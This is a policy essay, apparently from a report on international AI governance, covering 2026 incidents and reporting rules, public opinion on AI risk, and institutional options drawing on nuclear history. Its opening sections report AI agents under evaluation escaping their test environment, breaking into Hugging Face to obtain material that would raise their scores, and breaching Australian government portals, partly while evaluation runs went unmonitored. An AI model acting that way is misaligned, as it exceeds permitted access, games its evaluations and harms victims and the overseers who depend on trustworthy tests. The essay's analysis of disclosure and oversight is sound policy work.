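The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flawed software. The company ran them in an environment it considered highly isolated. The models escaped to the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain material that would raise their test scores, as Booth recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

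OpenAI's agents started trying to escape on about 9 July and got into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026), which relies on Reuters reporting. Hugging Face called the local police without knowing who was behind the attack, and announced the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its agents were responsible, so it probably found out around the time of that announcement or later. It admitted responsibility on 21 July.

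By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, 2026). Other governments seem to have learned of it from the news. On 26 August OpenAI published a full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a link to METR's investigation. In September it emerged that the agents had already hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses in May (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026).

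After the July attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar cases and found an earlier one in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It obtained non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

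OpenAI had passed up better opportunities to disclose the breach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and another executive met senior officials on 14 September. Hashim writes that neither appears to have mentioned the breach. On 16 September OpenAI published a policy that favours disclosing misbehaviour by its models even when the significance is uncertain. It disclosed several other incidents that day, but not the Australian one.

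Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident himself on 23 September, while in New York for the UN General Assembly. The UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI the same day, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A week later, OpenAI told officials in the state of New South Wales that a model had also obtained unpublished fire statistics there. They believe this also happened in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

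### What a deadline would have changed

The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already requires a firm in an essential sector to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. Suppose a similar rule had required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and that the company became aware of it on 12 August.

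| Days taken in the Medicare case | What happened | 72-hour rule | 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **92** | **66** | **64** |

Either deadline would have shortened the delay by less than a third. Even that would have helped, because Services Australia could have fixed the flaw in August, before anyone else found it. A contact point monitored day and night, like those in the nuclear convention, might have cut the last nine days to one. Combined with the 24-hour rule, that would have brought the total delay down to 56 days, nearly all of them before OpenAI knew anything.

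The choice between 24 and 72 hours matters a great deal while agents are still at large, but hardly at all for a breach that is already two months old. The July agents had access to Hugging Face's servers for roughly two days, so a warning on the third day would have come after the break-in was over.

A reporting deadline for OpenAI would have changed little in July. The company admitted responsibility within a few days of discovering it, and the discovery had taken longer than that. Requiring the victim to report might have helped more. If Hugging Face had alerted a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency had asked every large AI developer to check its own tests, OpenAI might have recognised its agents sooner. Google's conduct makes a clearer case for a deadline on developers. According to Hashim, Google's models hacked other companies in May, and Google discovered this in July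 but disclosed nothing until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it in mid-September. A 72-hour rule that included public disclosure would have brought the news forward by at least six weeks.

A reporting deadline does not help if nobody notices the incident, as with the probing of Hugging Face in May. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default. OpenAI has since said that its new monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff immediately. A reporting rule would therefore work much better alongside a duty to monitor, including during tests.

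OpenAI says it stayed silent between August and September because it wanted to investigate and give Australia a full account, as Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). Waiting is a natural instinct, and early reports do contain mistakes, but a staged rule like Europe's lets a developer send a warning of a few sentences first and a full account later. OpenAI now concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it also offers to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

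### When the warning is itself dangerous

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before they told the public. They named no algorithms, kept their methods secret and said they saw no immediate threat to the public.

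The United States passed the warning on selectively. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, which the discovery does not affect. The government also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the weaknesses were new and real (The Record, December 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). Neither company has said that it told China or any other government that might depend on the same algorithms.

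There was good reason for this caution. A description of the Medicare flaw would mainly have helped Australia fix it, but a description of how to break widely used encryption would help anyone who wanted to read other people's secrets. No government will promise to send a rival such a description. It could promise to share the protective advice, in this case to switch to the newer standards, with every country at the same time. Some risk would remain, because other researchers who learn that a weakness exists will know it is worth looking for. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If so, keeping other countries uninformed gains little time and leaves them exposed.

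A rule modelled on the nuclear convention would not have covered the discovery, because there was no accident. The models did what their developers had asked of them. Governments that want to hear about such findings would need an agreement that covers dangerous new capabilities as well as incidents.

### Why warnings fail

Definitions of an incident can be too narrow to cover even some accidents. According to Booth, California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The July escape fell below that threshold. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, says that the legislature's original version would have covered the escape and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened the text.

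A company's own criteria for disclosure can also be narrow. Before the agent broke into the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. This attempt was a sign of what the agent would do next, but OpenAI decided that it did not meet the company's criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access".

Companies that fear liability have a reason to read any definition narrowly. Bores praised OpenAI for coming forward but also called the July attack a "crime", and a company's lawyers might conclude from this that silence is safer. Under NIS2, the mere act of notification does not increase a firm's liability. The firm is still liable for the incident itself, so victims lose nothing. An international agreement could copy this clause, but each country would have to put it into its own law before companies could rely on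 it.

Companies and governments also keep secrets for other reasons. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but had not named them by late September, according to Smalley and Greig. The victims may prefer not to be named, and publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it invites attacks. A confidential notice to governments would avoid both problems. It would be harder to get governments to report their own incidents. They will probably want to exempt military and intelligence systems, as they did with nuclear weapons in 1986, although an accident with one of those systems might be the most likely to start a conflict.

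If every escape from a test environment led to an urgent call to Beijing, officials there would soon stop treating the calls as urgent. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, and the company's search for past cases covered billions of test and training runs. A severity scale could limit immediate calls to serious cases, with the rest reported in a regular written summary. The summary would also show whether minor escapes were becoming more common.

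A false warning is harder to guard against. A government that had deliberately attacked a rival's computers could use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent, and the rival would have no easy way to check. Records of the agent's actions would make an honest warning more believable, but they could reveal how the model works and what it can do, which is what each side most wants to keep from the other.

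## Making governments and the public treat the risk as urgent

A government can believe a warning about AI and still do nothing, because it has more pressing problems. People who want international limits therefore put much of their effort into getting the risk "recognised", which can mean that people have heard of it, believe it is real, rank it above other problems, or act on it. In 2026 pollsters found that many voters believed the risk was real, but found little sign that they gave it priority. Voters who did act complained mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

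### What people have heard and what they believe

Pollsters usually ask whether people have heard of AI, which is easier to answer than whether they know why some researchers fear losing control of it. In spring 2025 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about AI. A median of 34% said a lot, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), a survey of 37 countries, reports that awareness has grown since then. But people can hear a lot about AI and still know little about the race to build it. In June 2026 a third of Americans told Pew Research Center that they weren't sure which nation was more advanced in AI.

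Many Americans believe the danger could be extreme. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked a national sample of adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% said very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it, so these answers do not mean that 73% expect a disaster. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

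Other countries are less alarmed. In a nine-country survey, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe (Dessewffy, *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, 2026). In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. The gap with Asia is larger. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025).

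### What voters put first and what they do

A poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026, found that about eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But respondents can call any number of issues very important. When Gallup asked American voters about their priorities for November's midterm elections, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came out on top, so a politician focusing on voters' top three issues would not have chosen AI (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

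Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about losing control of it. Asked to choose, 52% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. On jobs, the AP-NORC poll found that about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

Most Americans would support strict rules for AI companies if someone else proposed them. Quinnipiac found that 86% want the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. When given four options for what the companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. But voters who want strict rules have no obvious party to support. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026)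 reports that 23% of Americans trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

Data centres are the exception, because voters can block them directly. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that in May 2026 seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their area, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, so a company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water, without making its models any safer.

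Governments can also be concerned about a risk but unprepared for it. Global Issues reported that in November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, compared with six in low-income countries.

### Whether it takes a disaster

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm or near miss that moves an issue up the political agenda. John Kingdon developed much of the theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), from 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He describes three mostly independent streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the political mood. New policy becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a short "policy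 window". A disaster can open the window, but it does not supply a proposal. Kingdon also found that an event usually moves an issue up the agenda only if it confirms a worry people already had or follows similar events.

Thomas Birkland tested these ideas on natural disasters and industrial accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and within 17 months Congress had passed an oil pollution law, ending a deadlock of well over a decade. Birkland also found that earthquakes did more to change policy than hurricanes, because seismologists and engineers formed an organised community with proposals ready, while no similar group lobbied on hurricanes. Nuclear accidents had a more ambiguous effect. Opponents of nuclear power saw Three Mile Island as proof that reactors were dangerous, while the industry pointed out that the containment had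 held.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was sudden and public, and it confirmed a worry that researchers had voiced for years. But it did little damage, and people disagreed about whether to blame the agents or the company. Near misses can even reassure people. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people who knew of an earlier near miss were more willing to take a risk than those who did not, apparently because they counted the near miss as a success. A minister who hears that AI agents escaped and nobody was hurt might also count that as a success.

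American opinion hardly moved on the one question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after the incident. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. This is weak evidence, because a question about daily life could miss a growing fear of catastrophe. But most of the longer rise in concern also came before the incident. Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to half by 2025, and was 52% in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. In Britain, by contrast, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry after a week of prominent warnings in September.

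Some people think it would be reckless to wait for a larger event. On 6 July, three days before OpenAI's agents began trying to escape, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argued in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that public concern is "a resource" governments should use to build institutions before it fades or a crisis forces them to act. They want an international AI agency that a coalition of willing states could start without waiting for the United States and China. Anthony Downs had described how concern fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), arguing that the public typically discovers a problem with alarm, realises how much a solution would cost, and loses interest. But he also thought that organisations founded during the alarm often outlive it, which supports the case for founding one early.

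The main argument for patience is that a crisis can achieve what years of persuasion cannot. Chernobyl, for example, led to a notification convention within five months. If Kingdon and Birkland are right, it still makes sense to draft a treaty now, because although advocates will mostly fail to get it adopted now, they will have something to offer when a policy window opens. But nobody can plan for the size of the event, and a disaster large enough to persuade every government might also be too large to recover from.

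### Statements, letters and insiders

Experts have tried to create urgency without a disaster by signing open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published one asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company paused.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it asked for nothing specific, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it with independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement had some traceable political effect. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of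 the European Commission, read it out in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Britain announced its AI safety summit about a week after the statement appeared, although its officials had probably started planning before then.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Bengio and Hinton, as well as former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted such a ban. The three texts suggest a trade-off between specifying what governments should do and gaining the signatures of the people with the most power over AI, who may sign a vague statement because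 it commits them to nothing.

Insiders might be more persuasive because they know the technology and many own shares in their companies, so they could lose money in a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their chief executives followed in September, but Stokel-Walker wrote that those who backed Amodei's call for a slower pace stopped "short of helping sketch out the details".

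These calls had a mixed reception. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord seventeen days after Amodei's essay. Between the essay and the accord, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The executives may therefore have helped bring about a voluntary domestic agreement, but they did not persuade their own government to support international control. Tony Oweke, the former UN negotiator, told Stokel-Walker that the calls created political impetus but were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run.

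The public may also discount warnings from AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and only 3% have a lot.

### Briefings and experiments

Legislators are few and can act directly, so some campaigners brief them individually. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, reported in 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, and that very few had been up to date on AI and its risks. By that December, more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is encouraging for the group, but ControlAI chose whom to approach, and the politicians who agreed to meet were probably more sympathetic than those who did not. Backbenchers also risk very little by adding their names to a campaign.

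A randomised experiment avoids the first of these problems. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some legislators received a story, others received expert information, and a control group received a plain message. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports that the story and the expert information both led to more engagement, such as clicks on links, than the plain message, and that the story did about as well as the expert information. Campaigners who assume that politicians need technical detail may therefore be wasting effort. But clicks are weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and some may have come from assistants.

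Researchers could follow the effect further by looking at what legislators say afterwards. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) assembled about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, from January 2023 to April 2026, to study debates about AI and work. If campaigners briefed a random half of the legislators willing to meet them first, and the rest a year later, a collection like this would show whether the first group started talking about AI sooner.

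Some critics argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction.

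This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't settle the argument about politics, because parliaments do have limited time, and a committee that spends a month on extinction cannot spend it on discrimination. The participants also saw headlines only briefly, whereas real coverage goes on for years. Still, the results give campaigners little reason to hide either kind of risk. They also suggest that a politician who wants voters to care about AI should start with present harms, which already worry them more.

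### What world leaders now talk about

Each September, leaders and ministers from nearly every country speak in the UN General Assembly's General Debate. In 2026, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, or 66%. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave this figure when closing the debate and said only five delegations had raised AI four years earlier. More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights.

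Other people have counted differently, as the table shows. The Associated Press made its count in September 2023, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses figures from DigWatch, an online observatory of digital policy.

| General Assembly of | Who or what raised AI | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 speakers | Associated Press; Gill |
| 2017 | 2 mentions | DigWatch |
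| 2022 | 5 delegations | Rahman |
| 2023 | More than 20 speakers | Associated Press |
| 2023 | About 39 speeches | DigWatch |
| 2026 | 128 of 194 speeches | Rahman |
| 2026 | 135 leaders | Gill |

The two counts for 2026 probably measure slightly different things. Rahman counted speeches in the General Debate. Gill counted leaders who raised concerns over AI during the whole "high-level week", which also included a Security Council meeting on AI and many other events. He must have counted some ministers as "leaders" to reach 135, because only 132 of the debate's speakers were heads of state or government, a crown prince, vice-presidents or deputy prime ministers. The gap for 2023 is larger, perhaps because the Associated Press finished counting before the debate ended or left out passing mentions that DigWatch included.

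The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Rahman's comparison starts in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and gives a 26-fold increase. A comparison starting from DigWatch's count for 2023 gives only a little more than a threefold increase. dig.watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025) classified 297 of the 1,281 arguments in the 2025 debate as about AI and digital issues, but a count of arguments can't be converted into a count of speeches. Without comparable figures for 2024 and 2025, it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from the incidents and warnings of summer 2026.

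A speech can mention AI without expressing fear of it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" to spread the technology's benefits, and that Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan asked for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan backed calls to slow frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, describes dozens of leaders calling for urgent action against catastrophic risks. Some leaders did call for it, and several groups of states signed declarations that month. The Center on International Cooperation notes that Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats" a few days before the session. But Rahman's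 128 speeches include some by leaders who mainly wanted more AI, so a separate count of the worried leaders would be far more informative.

China's leaders say less in public about extreme risks, so small changes in official language attract attention. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

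An essay in *Qiushi* signals to officials which ideas the party considers acceptable, but it doesn't commit the government to anything. It may also be aimed at foreign readers, since a country that is behind in chips would gain if its rival slowed down. Even so, it makes it harder to sustain the American argument that Beijing does not take the danger seriously and would never hold back. By printing such a warning for its own officials, the government has at least given them permission to plan for the danger.

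### Urgency as a reason to race

A government alarmed by a dangerous technology may decide to build it before its rivals do. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that extremely powerful new bombs were possible and hinted that Germany might be working on them. The warning led in stages to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Germany had given up any serious attempt at a bomb by 1942. American investigators had found evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the project continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left it on grounds of conscience at that point.

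In the late 1950s many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence lowered its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because an armaments programme creates supporters who keep backing it after the fear that started it has gone.

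AI has already produced similar reactions. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI as capable as people. A year later the White House compared the urgency of its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, with that of the Manhattan Project. At the UN in September 2026, Trump promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in". Emmanuel Macron asked for stronger oversight and said in the same speech that France intended to join the race to build frontier models.

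Fear has sometimes led to restraint instead. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. The film was hardly the main cause. But while Einstein's 1939 letter made Roosevelt afraid of what Germany might do with a bomb, by the 1980s Reagan was also afraid of nuclear war itself, which more American missiles could not prevent.

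Campaigners can use this difference. A warning that China might soon overtake the United States is a reason to speed up, whereas a warning that nobody knows how to control the most capable systems is a reason for both countries to slow down, because the winner would be in danger too. American voters seem open to the second message. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important, compared with eight in ten for human control. But even a government that accepts the danger might conclude that its own developers are the most careful and should therefore build these systems first. Removing that temptation would take some assurance that the rival had slowed down as well, which better messages cannot provide.

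### Fatigue, party division and self-interest

People may take repeated warnings less seriously if nothing happens. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Successful prevention can also damage a forecaster's reputation. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers before the year 2000, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

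AI warnings are particularly exposed to this because some include dates. Former insiders have spoken of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, and if that hasn't happened by 2031, opponents of regulation will quote them. More careful forecasts would not entirely solve the problem. If the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 were really 10%, an accurate warning would look mistaken nine times out of ten. The best response is to predict things people can check sooner, such as which dangerous abilities models will have next year or how often agents will break out of their test environments. A forecaster who gets those right will keep some credibility even if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

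Party division is a newer danger in the United States. In June 2025 Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been more worried in earlier years. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, Labow reports. The two questions differ, so the results don't prove that a gap has opened. But Trump spent that month arguing against a slowdown, and voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from their party's leaders. If AI safety became a Democratic cause, each change of government could reverse American policy, and other countries would have less reason to trust American promises.

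Partisan division isn't inevitable. A majority of Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, and Labow finds that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise human control. The parties disagree much more about the environment and competition with other countries, so a campaign that tied AI safety to climate policy would probably lose Republicans. Dessewffy finds that hostility to AI on the left is an Anglo-American phenomenon and warns Europe's left against importing it. Signatories to the October 2025 statement were deliberately recruited from both ends of American politics, and other campaigns could do the same.

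The remaining charge is that companies spread alarm to obtain rules that favour them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November 2026 proposals as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable in general. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors for the day. Large AI companies can afford compliance departments that a new competitor cannot, so they might well gain from expensive rules. They might also gain from frightening people, because warnings that their products could end the world make those products sound powerful.

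But a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to profit. Many people who give the same warning have no financial interest in it, and some gave up money or position to give it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Campaigners who distrust the companies most, such as Aguirre, want harsher rules than the companies propose, including criminal liability for executives. Chesterman and Hall sensibly write that companies should be heard but "should not set the terms". When a company suggests a rule, governments can ask whom it would burden most. If it exempted small developers and burdened the market leader most, that leader would be unlikely to be using it to shut out competitors.

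## Choosing the institution's job: set standards, inspect, or build AI jointly

Governments worried enough to create an international body for AI still have to decide what it should do. It could be a small office that writes safety standards, an agency that inspects data centres, or the owner of the only laboratory in the world allowed to build frontier AI. A government risks far more by handing its best AI to a shared laboratory than by helping to write standards, so the choice affects whether states will agree to anything.

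Governments may not need a new body to coordinate AI development. Maas and Villalobos (2023) point out in *International AI Institutions* that countries can rely on national laws that affect foreign companies, apply existing international law to AI, or give existing organisations more to do. Governments have increasingly preferred to extend existing institutions, which makes a large new agency less likely.

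### What an international body could do

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, identify eight functions for international bodies. Maas and Villalobos sort 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. The lists overlap a lot, and six jobs cover nearly everything on them.

Building consensus requires the least from states, which only have to send people and share some data. A scientific panel like the IPCC gives governments a common account of the danger, and a political forum like the G7 helps them agree on a response. But a forum that includes everyone is slow and tends to settle for whatever its least willing member accepts, and its statements may not be binding.

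Setting international standards saves each country from working out its own safety rules, and developers from satisfying dozens of incompatible ones. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, does this for aircraft. Industry experts draft its standards, for example on flight recorders and collision warnings, and member states put them into national law. According to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies by outside experts, the organisation cannot punish a country that ignores a standard, but other countries can refuse that country's planes. AI standards would have to change much faster than aviation standards, and they would do little to stop a government that hoped to get ahead by ignoring them.

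Enforcing limits is meant to solve that problem, because states have less reason to race if an agency can check that the others are holding back. States would have to open data centres to inspectors or accept controls on AI chips, much as they let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Maas and Villalobos also describe a milder design by Robert Trager and others, in which an international body would only certify that a country regulates its developers properly. Certified countries would put up trade barriers against the rest. Foreign inspectors would see fewer company secrets, but other countries would have to trust each government to police its own firms.

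An emergency body would pass on warnings and coordinate the response when an AI system causes harm across borders. It would need states to staff a contact point and admit their accidents. Maas and Villalobos found few proposals for such a body. In one, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman propose a "Geotechnology Stability Board" that could also block uploads of highly dangerous models. Blocking them early matters because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

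Safety research benefits every developer, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Joint research could make up for the resulting shortage. States would need to supply money and computers, and companies would need to let outsiders study their models.

Finally, an international body could share AI's benefits with countries that cannot build frontier models. Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities, similarly negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. Rich states would have to pay. Ho and colleagues also warn that access to AI achieves little without education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use it. Sharing also conflicts with preventing misuse, because a model good enough to help a country's chemists may also help someone make a chemical weapon.

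One organisation could do several of these jobs, but some combinations are unwise. Ho and colleagues think a scientific panel and a safety laboratory would fit together well. An agency that both built AI and inspected developers would have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging its competitors or itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974.

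### The plan for a single owner of nuclear technology

On 24 January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. Nobody voted against it. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, notes that the Soviet Union had made sure in advance that, on security matters, the commission would answer to the Security Council, where each permanent member had a veto.

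The American plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They finished their report in March 1946.

The consultants doubted that inspection alone could work. The early stages of producing nuclear fuel are the same whether a country wants electricity or bombs, so an inspector at a national uranium plant would have to guess the government's intentions. The consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and reactor that could contribute to a weapon. If no country could lawfully mine uranium, finding a national mine would prove a violation, whatever the mine's stated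 purpose.

Countries would keep their power stations and peaceful research, under licence and inspection. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. It would also spread its own plants across several countries, so that no government would have a decisive advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find every sign that the consultants sincerely thought the plan could work.

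President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch opened on 14 June with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had already made several changes to the plan. Private companies would keep mining and refining uranium. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its veto to escape it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

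Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs, which were all American, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would set the penalties for violations in its own laws, and the veto would stay.

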